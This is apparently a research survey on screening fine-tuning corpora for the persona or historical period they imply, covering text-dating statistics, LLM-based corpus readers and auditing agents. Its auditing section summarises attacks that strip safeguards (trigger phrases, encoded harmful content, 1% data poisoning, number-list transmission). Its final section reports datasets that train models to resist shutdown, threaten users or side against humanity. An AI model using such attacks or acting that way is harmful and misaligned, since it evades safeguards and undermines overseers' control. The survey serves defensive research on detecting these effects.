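A text's vocabulary can indicate when it was written, even if it contains no dates. In *Temporal Language Models for the Disclosure of Historical Text*, De Jong, Rode and Hiemstra (2005) proposed dividing a dated collection into periods, recording how often each word occurs in each period, and finding the period whose usage best matches an undated text. For example, in a collection of recent news, the word "tsunami" suggests 2004 or 2005.

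Kumar and colleagues estimate the probability of a word w in a period t as

p(w | t) = λ · count(w, t) / N(t) + (1 − λ) · count(w) / N

where N(t) is the number of words in that period, N is the number in the whole collection, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The second term is called smoothing. Without it, a single word that the collection happens to lack for the 1840s would rule out the 1840s completely.

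If the word w occurs n(w) times in a corpus D, the log-likelihood of each period is a sum over words:

log P(D | t) = Σ n(w) log p(w | t)

Bayes' rule combines this likelihood with a prior P(t) to give a posterior probability for each period. Kumar and colleagues set the prior from the number of training documents in each period. A screen should put most of the prior probability on the present, because most fine-tuning corpora are modern.

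De Jong and colleagues use a slightly different score:

Score(D, t) = Σ P(w | D) log [p(w | t) / p(w | C)]

where P(w | D) is the share of the corpus's words that are w and p(w | C) is the word's frequency in the whole dated collection. This ranks periods in the same order as the log-likelihood, because it only divides by the length of the corpus and subtracts an amount that is the same for every period. It also avoids the overconfidence that comes from treating related words as independent.

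In 2008, Kanhabua and Nørvåg, in *Improving Temporal Language Models For Determining Time of Non-Timestamped Documents*, added a weight called temporal entropy:

TE(w) = 1 + (1 / log K) Σ P(t | w) log P(t | w)

Here K is the number of periods and P(t | w) is the share of the word's occurrences that fall in period t. The weight is 1 for a word that occurs in only one period and 0 for a word that occurs equally often in all of them. On web pages from news sites, the original method chose the right 12-month period 53.6% of the time. Keeping phrases such as "United States" together and filtering out some words raised this to 69.0%, and a version that also used temporal entropy reached 71.6%.

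The same researchers tried dating a page only when the best period scored well above the second best. The strictest threshold raised precision from 54% to 91% but reduced recall to 33%. That may be a good tradeoff for screening, because a corpus with no clear period is usually no cause for concern.

### How large the errors are

The best recent date predictors are small language models fine-tuned on dated passages. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a model called DeBERTa on 66,000 passages published between the 1700s and the 2020s. The model gives a probability for each of 36 ten-year bins. In training, the target for a passage from 1883 is a bell curve centred on that year with a standard deviation of 15 years, so a near miss is penalised less than a distant one. The table compares the model's error with results on other kinds of text, including Greek papyri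 from *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026).

| Text | Study | Mean error (years) | Mean error when always guessing one date (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia biographies, 3800 BC to AD 2010 | Kumar and colleagues | 37 | 81 |
| Short stories, 1798 to 2008 | Kumar and colleagues | 23 | 37 |
| Greek papyri | *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* | 55 | 184 |
| Short English passages, 1831 to 1930 | Underwood and colleagues | 17 | not reported |

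The 17-year figure comes from a measure that also rewards precise predictions, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. Because Kumar and colleagues first removed all dates from their texts, their errors reflect vocabulary alone.

These errors are for single texts. With the same correlation of 0.05 as in the bird-name arithmetic, averaging over 208 answers shrinks the random error by a factor of about four. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the answers share, for instance because they belong to an old-fashioned genre.

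Underwood and colleagues rank each passage against genuine passages of similar date and length, to account for dating errors that the two share. A predicted date of 1907 for a passage that should sound like 1880 means little if genuine passages from 1880 also tend to get that prediction. A screen could rank a corpus's answers against ordinary modern answers in the same way, and flag the corpus if its answers consistently look older.

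Their predictor would be of little use on bird names, because they trained it only on passages of at least one full sentence. Comparing two language models might work better on fragments. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained one model on English text from before 1931 and a "modern twin" with the same architecture on web text. A screen could subtract the twin's log-probability for each response from the pre-1931 model's, then add up the differences over the corpus. The total would be a log-likelihood ratio for pre-1931 against modern writing, but it could not distinguish the 1840s from the 1920s.

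Some evidence suggests that the two models differ enough for this. Underwood and colleagues gave both models passages from 1831 to 1930 with a part missing, and several possible ways to fill the gap. The older model gave the genuine text the highest probability 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the other.

### A calculation with six bird names

Vocabulary-based dating should flag names from an old book that have fallen out of use, but not those that people still use. The data from Clarke and colleagues includes the 208 outdated names from Audubon and 171 that are still current, such as "Prothonotary Warbler". The table gives invented frequencies for six names, per 100,000 mentions of birds by name, and treats each name as a single unit.

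| Name | Status | 1840s | 1900s | 2010s | Temporal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic Yager | in Audubon, out of use | 20 | 2 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Black-capped Titmouse | in Audubon, out of use | 40 | 8 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Prothonotary Warbler | in Audubon, still in use | 20 | 25 | 25 | 0.005 |
| Sharp-shinned Hawk | in Audubon, still in use | 40 | 50 | 40 | 0.005 |
| Black-legged Kittiwake | modern name for Audubon's "Kittiwake Gull" | 1 | 5 | 40 | 0.59 |
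| Canvasback | modern name for Audubon's "Canvas backed Duck" | 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.24 |

For a corpus containing only the two outdated names, the likelihoods are proportional to 20 × 40 = 800 for the 1840s, 2 × 8 = 16 for the 1900s and 1 × 1 = 1 for the 2010s. If the three decades are equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability of the 1840s is 800 / 817, or about 98%. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

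| Corpus | 1840s | 1900s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two outdated names | 97.9% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| The two Audubon names still in use | 26.2% | 41.0% | 32.8% |
| The two modern names | 0.2% | 9.1% | 90.7% |
| All four Audubon names | 96.8% | 3.0% | 0.2% |

The Audubon names that are still in use barely change the probabilities, and their temporal entropy is almost zero. A cruder screen that checked each answer against the index of Audubon's book would flag them as readily as the outdated names. Adding them to the outdated names hardly changes this posterior, but it would dilute a statistic that averages over examples.

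Equal priors are unrealistic for a screen. If the 1840s and the 1900s each have a prior probability of 0.1%, the two outdated names raise the probability of the 1840s to 44%, and a few more such names would be enough to identify the period.

The result also depends on smoothing. A modern collection may not contain "Arctic Yager" at all, in which case its frequency of 1 for the 2010s would come only from the chosen λ. Lowering that figure to 0.1 for both outdated names would make the evidence against the 2010s 100 times stronger without any new data.

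### Finding the words responsible

A posterior doesn't show a developer which words to look at. Log-odds with a Dirichlet prior, which Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn proposed in 2008 for comparing the language of political parties, ranks words by how strongly they distinguish one corpus from another. Let y be a word's count in the suspect corpus, which has n words in total, and let y′ and n′ be the same figures for the reference corpus. The prior adds α imaginary occurrences of the word to both corpora, in proportion to its frequency in general text, and α₀ is the sum of α over all words. Then

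δ = log [(y + α) / (n + α₀ − y − α)] − log [(y′ + α) / (n′ + α₀ − y′ − α)]

z = δ / √[1 / (y + α) + 1 / (y′ + α)]

The log-odds ratio δ is positive for words that are more common in the suspect corpus. Dividing δ by its approximate standard error gives z. Ranking words by z keeps a word that occurs once by accident from reaching the top of the list.

The same caution makes the method weak on a list in which every name occurs once. Suppose the reference corpus contains 10,000 modern answers to requests for a bird. Twenty of them give an outdated name, but none gives "Arctic Yager". Let α₀ be 1,000, and suppose each outdated name makes up one in 100,000 mentions in general text, so its α is 0.01. If each whole name counts as one word, "Arctic Yager" has a δ of 6.8, which means its odds are about 900 times higher in the suspect corpus. But its z is only 0.7, far too low to stand out.

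Counting all 208 outdated names as a single category raises z to 21. A corpus of the 171 Audubon names still in use scores −0.2 on the same category, so the screen would correctly not flag it. But someone has to define the category before looking at the suspect corpus, because a category made from the corpus's own words would give any specialist dataset a high score.

Historical dictionaries or lists of renamed species could supply such categories, but they need checking. Clarke and colleagues used a list that pairs Audubon's outdated names with modern ones. They found that five entries named the wrong species and another paired an old name with itself.

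Jensen–Shannon divergence can also compare word frequencies, and it is a reasonable first check for whether a vocabulary is unusual. Compared with everyday answers, both the outdated bird names and a list of enzymes would score close to 1. The log-odds scores can then show which words account for the difference, and the posterior over decades can show whether those words are old.

### What goes wrong in dated text

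Old names are hard to count because they are rare and made up of ordinary words. "Swallow-tailed" and "Hawk" are both still common, but "Swallow-tailed Hawk" is outdated because the bird is now called the Swallow-tailed Kite. Splitting names into words therefore loses most of the evidence, but a screen that counts whole names may find only a few occurrences in each decade.

Scanning errors make old names rarer still. If software has a 2% chance of misreading each character, independently of the others, it gets all 21 characters of "Black-capped Titmouse" right only 65% of the time. Old print is also harder to scan than new print, so the loss is greatest in the decades when the name was common. In *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?*, the best dating method's mean error rose from 55 years on clean text to 97 years when 20% of characters were wrong. Levine and colleagues also found that newer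 transcription systems based on vision-language models tended to insert modern facts into old texts.

A collection's dates can also be wrong. *SiDiaC-v.2.0* (2026), a collection of dated Sinhala texts, distinguishes the year of issue from the year of writing because a library may hold a printed edition that is centuries newer than its text. If dated by year of issue, a modern facsimile of Audubon's book would add all 208 outdated names to a recent decade. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model trained on classical Chinese from before 1840, dates books by when they were written. A language model classified 9,643 books from their titles, categories, lengths and first 160 characters. Another 5,291 texts from religious canons skipped this step, although one canon is a 20th-century edition whose files include editorial matter.

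Some fields keep old words in daily use. A lawyer still writes "heretofore", and a priest may use a prayer book from 1662. Using a reference corpus from the same field avoids mistaking such words for signs of an earlier period, because a modern contract is then compared with other modern contracts and not with chat messages.

Place names can date a text precisely, but some places are renamed more than once as borders or governments change. "Ceylon" suggests a text from before 1972, when the country became Sri Lanka. "St Petersburg" fits the years before 1914 and those since 1991, so the posterior over dates has two peaks. Lviv was Lemberg to its Austrian rulers and Lwów to Poles, so the name used depends on the writer's nationality as much as on the date. Institutions also keep old names, as the Bombay High Court did long after the city became Mumbai in 1995.

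Short texts cause larger errors than any of these. When Kumar and colleagues dated Wikipedia's lists of events for individual years, their model placed several lists from around AD 150 to 250 in the second century BC. The lists were only 40 to 50 words long, and words such as "Roman", "Greek" and "Han" were even more common in the biographies from the earlier period.

### The period discussed and the period of writing

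Kanhabua and Nørvåg point out that a document from 2002 can be about the Viking Age, and *It's High Time* (2025), a survey of research on questions about time, treats dating a text and dating its subject as separate tasks. A screen for personas needs the date of writing, because training on a modern history of the 1850s should not teach a model to answer as though it lived then. But a modern history and a letter from the period can have the same histogram of the years they mention.

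Vocabulary can separate the period a text describes from the period it was written in if the developer uses two sets of dated text. Kumar and colleagues trained their model on modern biographies, grouped by when the subjects lived, so its probabilities mostly reflect what people write about each period. Underwood and colleagues grouped passages by publication date, so their predictor also learned how people wrote. In their example, a medical textbook from 1888 calls the heartbeat the "real cause" of blood flow, while a modern language model writes of a "primary driver". Every word in the modern version existed in 1888, but "primary driver" is rare before 1960. A modern history of the 1850s should get an old date from a model trained like Kumar's and a recent date from one trained like Underwood's, while letters written in the 1850s should get an old date from both.

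The biography model also dated short stories to within 23 years on average, so the words used to write about a period overlap considerably with the words used during it.

The latest thing that a corpus mentions is often more informative than the average date of its references. A modern historian of the 1850s may well mention something later, such as the telephone, which a writer in 1855 couldn't. *Lüshi-1840* uses this rule to remove misdated books, which it identifies by at least five late reign names or three citations of modern scholars. Such filters still miss a good deal. Levine and colleagues filtered their training data for anachronistic phrases, but the trained model still contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War.

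The absence of later references is also evidence, if answers on the subject would normally include some. If 2% of ordinary answers on a subject mention something from after 1860, the chance that none of 208 independent answers does so is 0.98²⁰⁸, or about 1.5%. One-line answers that name a bird would almost never include such a reference anyway, so its absence from them is not evidence of an earlier period.

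Relative time expressions are hard to use in a histogram, but they point directly to the time of writing when they occur next to a known event. "The war with Mexico ended last year" places its writer in 1849. A screen could look for the year that makes the most such sentences true. The table shows the values these statistics would typically have for two corpora about the same decade.

| Statistic | Letters from the 1850s | A modern history of the 1850s |
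|---|---|---|
| Histogram of years | 1850s and earlier | mostly 1850s |
| Words about the period | 1850s | 1850s |
| Style of writing | 1850s | present |
| Latest thing mentioned | 1850s | often later |
| Year implied by "last year" or "now" | 1850s | present |

A good enough modern imitation of an 1850s letter would resemble the genuine letters in every row, and recent models come close in style. When OpenAI's GPT-6 writes in the style of 1884, Underwood and colleagues' predictor usually dates the text to within four years of 1884. They also trained a classifier to distinguish genuine period text from language models' imitations, and it reached an AUROC of 0.96 on models it had not seen in training. But for a developer worried about personas, an imitation is as concerning as a genuine letter, because both imply an author who lives in the 1850s.

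Most of these statistics are useless for the bird names, which come without sentences, tenses or events. A screen could instead count how often outdated terms come with the current name or a word such as "formerly", which a modern writer on the history of ornithology would usually add. None of the 208 names in the bird-name corpus has such an explanation. Each is the whole answer to a plain request for a bird, as if it were the name everyone uses.

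## How can a language model describe the author a whole corpus implies?

A developer could show a language model the corpus and ask who would have written it. Searching for an implied person otherwise requires a database of people, and dating a vocabulary requires a dated collection of text, but language models have already been trained on a great deal of text about people and periods. The model's answer could also include traits that no database lists, such as a bad temper. Nobody appears to have published a test of this on corpora that imply a particular person. Ye and colleagues gave models whole datasets of about 150 examples, some of which produce a 19th-century persona when used for training, but asked them to predict the effects of training rather than describe an author.

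### An idea from literary criticism

The American critic Wayne Booth introduced the term "implied author" in 1961. He argued that readers inevitably picture the person who would write a book the way it is written, and that this person is not the same as the real author. *Implied Author* (2013), a reference article on the concept, gives the example of Tolstoy, who was much less convinced of many of his ideas than the authors his late works imply.

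The implied author also differs from the narrator, who tells the story. In the Hitler biography the narrator is Hitler, but a critic might say the implied author is a modern researcher who compiled facts about him. GPT-4.1 took on the narrator's identity. The bird-name corpus has almost no narrator, only a choice of words. For both corpora, we can ask who would give all of these answers sincerely.

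Critics of Booth's idea object that neither he nor his followers showed how to identify the implied author of a given text. *Implied Author* accepts this objection and adds that every reading constructs a slightly different author. A developer can measure that variation by asking several models the same question, with the examples in a different order each time, and counting how often the answers agree. Agreement doesn't prove that the answer is right, because readers also have stereotypes of the typical author of a period or genre, and models trained on similar text probably share them. The prompt should therefore ask for evidence:

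> Suppose one person gave all these answers and meant them. Who would that be? Name up to five candidates, with a probability for each. A candidate can be a particular person, a kind of person, or an ordinary present-day assistant. In which decade is this person living, and how sure are you? List the examples that support each answer and those that count against it. If the answers seem to come from several people, describe each of them.

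The ordinary assistant serves the same purpose as the unknown person in the candidate search. The total probability the model gives to the other candidates, averaged over repeated readings, is a dataset-level statistic. A developer would need to compare it with the values for ordinary corpora, since Wen and Li found that "high" confidence means very different things in different models.

### Three ways to read a corpus

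The simplest method is to put the whole corpus in one prompt. The biography and the bird names fit easily because each is only a few thousand tokens (words or parts of words). With longer corpora, models have difficulty combining the evidence. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) gave models long lists of short texts and asked questions about the totals, such as which category was most common. Most models scored below 50% on 128,000 tokens. Giving them the correct category of every text raised scores by only 1 to 11 points, so most of the errors came from finding and adding up the relevant items.

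Newer models have the same weakness. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) found that GPT-5.4's score on this kind of question fell from 72% at 10,000 tokens to 48% at 320,000. On an easier test, which is mostly about finding particular items in a long text, it scored 93% to 95% at every length. A model like this would probably notice a single sentence naming Newton, but it might fail to combine 50 weak hints about him. Recognising a person is easier than exact counting in one respect, because a handful of the right facts can be enough.

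A second method is to summarise chunks of the corpus and then summarise the summaries, which *BooookScore* (2023) calls hierarchical merging. It also describes incremental updating, in which the model revises one running summary as it reads each chunk. This may handle connections between chunks better, but it needs more complicated prompts. It would let the model connect a mention of Cambridge in the first chunk with a loss on shares in the fortieth. But an early wrong guess could influence how the model reads every later chunk.

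The third method uses an agent, a model that can call tools to search the corpus and view samples. Searching is a poor way to find something unexpected, because a developer or agent who doesn't suspect Newton has no reason to search for lost investments. An agent can also miss evidence when it knows the question. On transcripts of a role-playing game, Bertsch and colleagues found that an agent limited to five steps scored 16 to 18 points lower than the same model reading the text directly.

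*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) compares versions of all three methods using GPT-5. It also tests recursive calls, in which the model writes code that divides the text, sends the pieces to copies of itself or to smaller models, and combines the results. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Method | Questions about totals (131,000 tokens) | Questions about pairs of items (32,000 tokens) |
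|---|---|---|
| Whole text in one prompt | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Summarising whenever the prompt fills up | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Agent with code and keyword search | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| Recursive calls, one level | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive calls, up to three levels | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The questions about pairs most resemble linking facts across examples, and recursive calls have their largest advantage there. But the table is a weak test of summarising. Both texts fit within GPT-5's 272,000-token limit, so the summarising agent may rarely have needed to summarise.

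Recursive calls can also waste a lot of computation. *Think, But Don't Overthink*, a 2026 reproduction with two open models, found that recursion could lead to redundant calls, long delays and very high token use. Sandlund found that models without special training divided the work badly, sometimes passing on the original question unchanged. He then trained a small model to split texts and merge the results while reading at most 8,000 tokens at a time. On texts of 80,000 to 320,000 tokens, it averaged 50% on questions about totals, compared with 52% for GPT-5.4 reading the whole text.

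### An agent that audits fine-tuning

The closest published test of a language model as a reader of fine-tuning corpora concerns deliberate attacks. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, considered a company that lets customers fine-tune its models and wants to catch those who use this to remove the models' safeguards. They reproduced eight attacks from earlier research:

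- Two train the model to comply with harmful requests when it receives a particular instruction.
- Two hide harmful content in a code.
- Two use insecure computer programs, in one case with a trigger phrase.
- One mixes 1% of harmful training data into ordinary data.
- One transmits bad behaviour through lists of numbers.

The five benign fine-tunes used two general assistant datasets, questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure programs written for teaching.

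OpenAI's moderation filter, which checks each example separately, flagged nothing in most of the attack datasets. In the dataset where 1% of the training data was harmful, it flagged some of the ordinary examples and none of the harmful ones.

Claude Sonnet 4 audited each fine-tune and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. Depending on the experiment, it could view training examples one at a time, request a summary of the whole dataset, question the model before and after fine-tuning, or run Python code. It could also run 330 harmful requests, adapted to the suspected attack. Egler and colleagues ran 20 audits of every fine-tune with each set of tools, which gave 160 audits of harmful fine-tunes and 100 of benign ones. The table shows the detection rate at three false positive rates.

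| Tools | No false positives | 1% | 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing examples | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Viewing and model queries | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Viewing, queries and summaries | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Viewing, queries and adapted requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| Viewing, queries, adapted requests and summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
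| All of these and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

Adding summaries to viewing and model queries raised detection at a 1% false positive rate from 20.3% to 43.7%. The summaries were particularly useful for finding the harmful 1% of the training data, which an auditor sampling a few lines would usually miss. Only the top row describes a screen that a developer could run before training, because model queries require the fine-tuned model. Egler and colleagues did not test viewing and summaries without queries, so the benefit of summaries before training is unknown.

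The figures at the 1% false positive rate are also fragile, because that rate here means one false alarm in 100 audits. Even if those audits were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 5%, and it is less certain than that because they are repeated audits of only five datasets. Adding Python to the other tools raised detection from 4.2% to 56.2% at the 1% level, but only from 59.5% to 60.1% at the 5% level, and the AUROC did not change. One or two benign audits with very high scores could explain the larger jump.

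More tools did not always help. Adding model queries to viewing reduced the AUROC from 0.849 to 0.788. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in 56 models with hidden behaviours, where tools that performed well alone often failed to help an investigating agent. A good description of the corpus may therefore be of little use if the agent doesn't act on it.

Repeating the audit helped much more. Egler and colleagues gave the reports of ten audits to another auditor, which could investigate further before choosing a final score. For auditors limited to viewing and queries, this raised detection at a 1% false positive rate from 20.3% to 50.7%. A similar approach might help with implied authors, since different readings may reveal different clues.

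None of the eight attacks implies a historical person or period. One gives the model a new identity, as an assistant that always obeys, but the training examples state it openly. The results show that an agent can find many dangerous datasets that a per-example filter misses, but they don't measure how often the agent would recognise that a dataset implies Hitler or the 19th century.

### Summaries that keep innocent details

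The summaries in this study would probably miss an implied author. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, read the dataset in chunks of 100 examples. Egler and colleagues told it to copy out any lines that indicated an attack and to "Respond only with these examples." They then asked for an overall summary of the risks, main concerns and possible remedies. This is a sensible way to find a few harmful lines in a large dataset, but the 208 bird names would span three chunks with no suspicious lines, so the model would have no examples from which to infer a century.

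Larger chunks would not solve the problem. The 90 questions about Hitler fit in one chunk, so the summariser would see every fact together, but its instructions would still be to return only suspicious lines. It might mention Hitler anyway, and the auditor might recognise him from examples it viewed directly, though nobody appears to have tested this. An average audit with viewing and queries lasted about 24 turns, enough to read a good part of the biography.

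A better prompt for this purpose would ask the model to record details that identify people and periods, whether or not they look suspicious. The following version is untested.

> Read these numbered examples and list the following, with example numbers and exact words for every entry. Do not judge whether the examples are suspicious, and record ordinary details as carefully as striking ones:
>
> 1. Facts about the speaker, such as birthplace, family, work, habits and opinions. List facts about other people separately.
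> 2. Dates, events and inventions, including the latest one mentioned, and any use of "now" or "last year".
> 3. Old, regional or specialist words, with the usual present-day word and the number of examples that use each.
> 4. Style, including spelling, formality and typical sentence length.
> 5. Anything missing from these examples that ordinary present-day answers to the same prompts would include.

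A second prompt would merge the records:

> Combine these records into one with the same headings. Add up the counts. Merge two entries only if they state the same fact, and keep the example numbers from both. Keep contradictions. Do not remove an entry because it is common or harmless.

The developer would then show a model the final record and ask the earlier question about who would give all of these answers. The example numbers let the developer check the original text behind any claim about the author. They follow a technique from *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025), in which the model labels each sentence of a summary with the paragraph it came from.

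The closest published test is in *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026). It uses 3,969 tasks to examine whether a fixed-size record of a long text holds enough evidence for a later decision. But the experiment starts with structured data, so it doesn't test whether a model can extract the right facts from ordinary prose.

The main weakness of the proposed prompt is the length of the record. If 100 examples contain 300 facts and the record has room for 30, the summariser must omit nine-tenths of them, and it will probably keep the most striking. Without a limit, the record of a large corpus could become too long to fit in one prompt. The third heading also depends on the summariser recognising "Arctic Yager" as an old name, which a small model might not do.

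To measure how much this matters, researchers could run the prompts on the biography mixed with other first-person answers, count how many of the 90 facts reach the final record, and compare how often a model names Hitler from the record and from the full text. They would also need to run the prompts on ordinary corpora, because a model told to look for old words may find them everywhere.

### Describing how two corpora differ

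A description of one corpus doesn't show whether it is unusual. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) introduced a method for comparing two sets of text. It searches for a statement s, such as "is military-related", that is true more often of examples from one set than of examples from the other. For a screen, the quantity to maximise is

Δ(s) = P(s is true of x | x from the suspect corpus) − P(s is true of x | x from the reference corpus)

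In the earlier illustration, 20 of 10,000 modern answers gave an outdated bird name. The statement "gives a bird name that is no longer in use" is true of 100% of the suspect corpus and 0.2% of the reference corpus, so Δ is 0.998. A 2023 paper on the same problem, *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, directs the search towards a goal, so a developer could ask only for differences in who the writer seems to be.

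The biography is harder to describe, because each statement has to be true or false of a single example. "Mentions Austria" might be true of only one or two answers. "Is consistent with the life of Adolf Hitler" is true of all 90, but it is also true of many ordinary answers, since plenty of people share his taste in music. If it is true of 40% of the reference corpus, Δ is 0.6. The developer should also try the names of similar people, such as other Austrians of the period, because they might score almost as well.

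A model has to read many examples together to propose Hitler as the author, but a judge can then check each answer separately and calculate the share that fits him.

The check should use examples that the model did not see when it proposed the description. Otherwise the description may only fit accidents of the examples that suggested it. The developer would follow these steps:

1. Divide both corpora into two halves, keeping paraphrases of the same question in the same half.
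2. Use one half of each corpus to generate descriptions.
3. Mix the remaining examples and ask a judge whether each description is true of each example, without revealing which corpus it came from.
4. Compare the two shares, allowing for the number of descriptions tested.

Suppose a description is true of 30 out of 100 held-out examples from the suspect corpus and 12 out of 100 from the reference corpus. If the corpora don't really differ, the chance of a difference of at least 0.18 in either direction is about 0.002. With 14 descriptions, a simple correction divides the usual 0.05 threshold by 14, giving 0.0036, so this description would pass.

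Passing shows only that the description distinguishes the corpora. The description "is about birds" would pass easily unless the reference corpus also consisted of answers about birds.

### Descriptions that sound right but don't predict

A study in another setting shows why this check is necessary. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied how a language model's behaviour changed as it learned to play Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation and conquest. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each game, then summarised the summaries from each stage of training. Claude Opus 4.5 read the results and proposed 14 hypotheses, including that the player became more aggressive.

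The researchers then gave language-model judges pairs of short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which came later. The judges answered once without a hypothesis and once with one. Only three of the 14 hypotheses significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

Yan and colleagues got much better results with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activations into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Individual features led to useful hypotheses in 9 of 20 cases, and groups of related features did so in 26 of 29.

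People were poor judges of which hypotheses would help. Three developers of the game environment rated the summariser's hypotheses as the most helpful and the easiest to interpret. But in a later test with 32 participants, one of six hypotheses from the summariser made people more accurate, compared with seven of 12 from the groups of features. A developer could similarly give a high rating to a description of an implied author that is vivid but useless.

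The 21% figure is not an estimate for fine-tuning corpora. The excerpts were only 250 tokens long, but many of the summariser's hypotheses were about strategy over a whole game. A true hypothesis could therefore fail because the excerpt was too short to show it. Descriptions of an implied author could fail in the same way if a judge sees only one answer at a time. A fairer test would show the judge groups of, say, ten held-out answers from the same corpus.

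In the most relevant result, the summariser largely missed a persona that the player developed during training. The player increasingly wrote like Napoleon or another emperor, using royal titles. Telling the judges about this raised their accuracy by 47 percentage points. The summariser was told to write a timeline of each game, including the exact text of its messages, and then to identify common strategies, mistakes and new behaviours. The titles therefore probably survived the first round of summaries and disappeared later, since the summariser was never told to describe who the player seemed to be.

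## How well can people and models predict a corpus's effect by reading it?

A developer usually asks who would have written a corpus to judge what training on it will do to a model. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested how well people and language models can predict that effect by reading the text. One includes a 19th-century persona among the effects to be predicted. The other covers only misbehaviour, such as deception, but it also tests harmless datasets and produces probabilities that a developer could act on.

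### Researchers against a language model

Ye and colleagues published 6,575 datasets of about 150 examples, each with a known effect on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. They chose datasets whose effects are hard to predict. In one of the eight effects, the trained model answers as though it lived in the 19th century or another past period. In the others, it encourages self-harm, approves of drunk driving, threatens the user, resists being shut down, expresses distress when criticised, favours academic careers, or sides with a more advanced civilisation against humanity.

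For the human study, 25 machine-learning researchers each read nine datasets and predicted which of the eight behaviours training would cause. They saw ten examples at first and could open the rest. One dataset displayed its behaviour openly as an attention check, and Ye and colleagues excluded the four researchers who got it wrong. The other 21 made 168 predictions about 64 datasets, taking a median of 2.6 minutes per prediction.

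Ye and colleagues selected each of the 64 datasets for one target behaviour, but every dataset also caused at least one other. They therefore scored the answers in two ways. The table compares the researchers' scores with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and those from answering "resists shutdown" every time.

| What counts as correct | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol | Random guessing | Always "resists shutdown" |
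|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour the dataset causes | 63% | 86% | 50% | 67% |
| Only the target behaviour | 21% | 57% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The more generous scoring overstates how well GPT-5.6 Sol predicts a dataset's effect. The model read each of the 64 datasets three times, and 110 of its 192 predictions named the target. Of the other 82, 64 predicted that the trained model would resist shutdown. Training on 43 of the datasets did have that effect, so 44 of these predictions counted as correct, while only 12 other predictions that missed the target gained credit. Ye and colleagues think shutdown resistance is so common because training on their datasets makes the small model engage with questions about shutdown instead of giving a stock disclaimer.

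Counting only the target better measures what a reader can learn from the text. On that measure, the model beat chance by 45 percentage points and the researchers beat it by 8. The 95% interval for the researchers' margin is about 14 points wide, so their true margin may be close to zero. Their accuracy rose with their stated confidence, so they had some sense of when they were guessing.

The 57% applies to 64 datasets that Ye and colleagues selected by how well models had predicted their effects, so it is not an estimate for the whole collection. They had already asked three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol, to predict the effect of every dataset. For the human study, they chose equal numbers of datasets that none, one, two and all three models had got right, which fixes the models' average accuracy on the 64 at 50%. This selection is less likely to explain the gap between Sol and the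 researchers, because both read the same datasets.

### What the auditors missed

All three auditors missed the target behaviour for 20% of the datasets. Three readers guessing independently would all have missed it about 67% of the time, so the auditors learned a good deal from the text. But they also knew the eight possible behaviours and that every dataset caused one of them, which a developer would not know.

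In a harder version of the test, Claude Opus 4.8 read each dataset without the list and described up to four likely effects in its own words. A judge then compared the best description with the target. It matched fully for 19% of the datasets, partly for 37%, weakly for 25% and not at all for 19%. A developer looking for an unknown persona also has no list, and such a low rate of full matches is a poor basis for approving a corpus.

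Neither version measures false alarms, because every dataset in the collection has an effect. Ye and colleagues also did not let the three auditors answer "none of these", because auditors had chosen it too often in an early experiment. A real screen has to allow that answer, since most corpora are harmless, but a model that gives it too readily will miss many harmful ones.

Averaging several answers from the same model gives more consistent results. For Luna, reliability was 0.67 for a single answer and 0.94 for the average of eight. Using a more expensive model did not always improve accuracy. Sol was the most accurate auditor on some groups of datasets, but Terra or Luna did better on others.

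Some predictions may be wrong because the effects vary between training runs. Ye and colleagues later extended the collection to 18 behaviours and retrained the small model on 540 of its datasets. Only 66% caused their target behaviour again under the stricter rule used for that release. Many of the others had weak effects close to the cut-off, and no reader could predict from the text whether such an effect would appear in a particular run.

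### The 19th-century datasets

Ye and colleagues report accuracy for each auditor and each group of datasets, but not for the 19th-century behaviour alone, so it is unclear whether auditors recognise the datasets for that behaviour more or less often than the rest.

The effect carries over well between models. Of the 19th-century datasets, 85% also produced their side effect on all five other models tested, which ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to Qwen3-14B, compared with 72% of the whole collection and 55% of the drunk-driving datasets. Ye and colleagues conclude that the side effects are largely properties of the data, which makes predicting them from the data a reasonable goal. Datasets whose effect all three auditors failed to predict carried over to every model less often (53%) than those that all three got right (84%).

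A dataset can count as working even if its effect is very small. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B never answered as a person from the past, so any such answer after training put it above its starting rate. To enter the collection, a 19th-century dataset needed only three answers out of 81 that the judge considered at least weakly historical.

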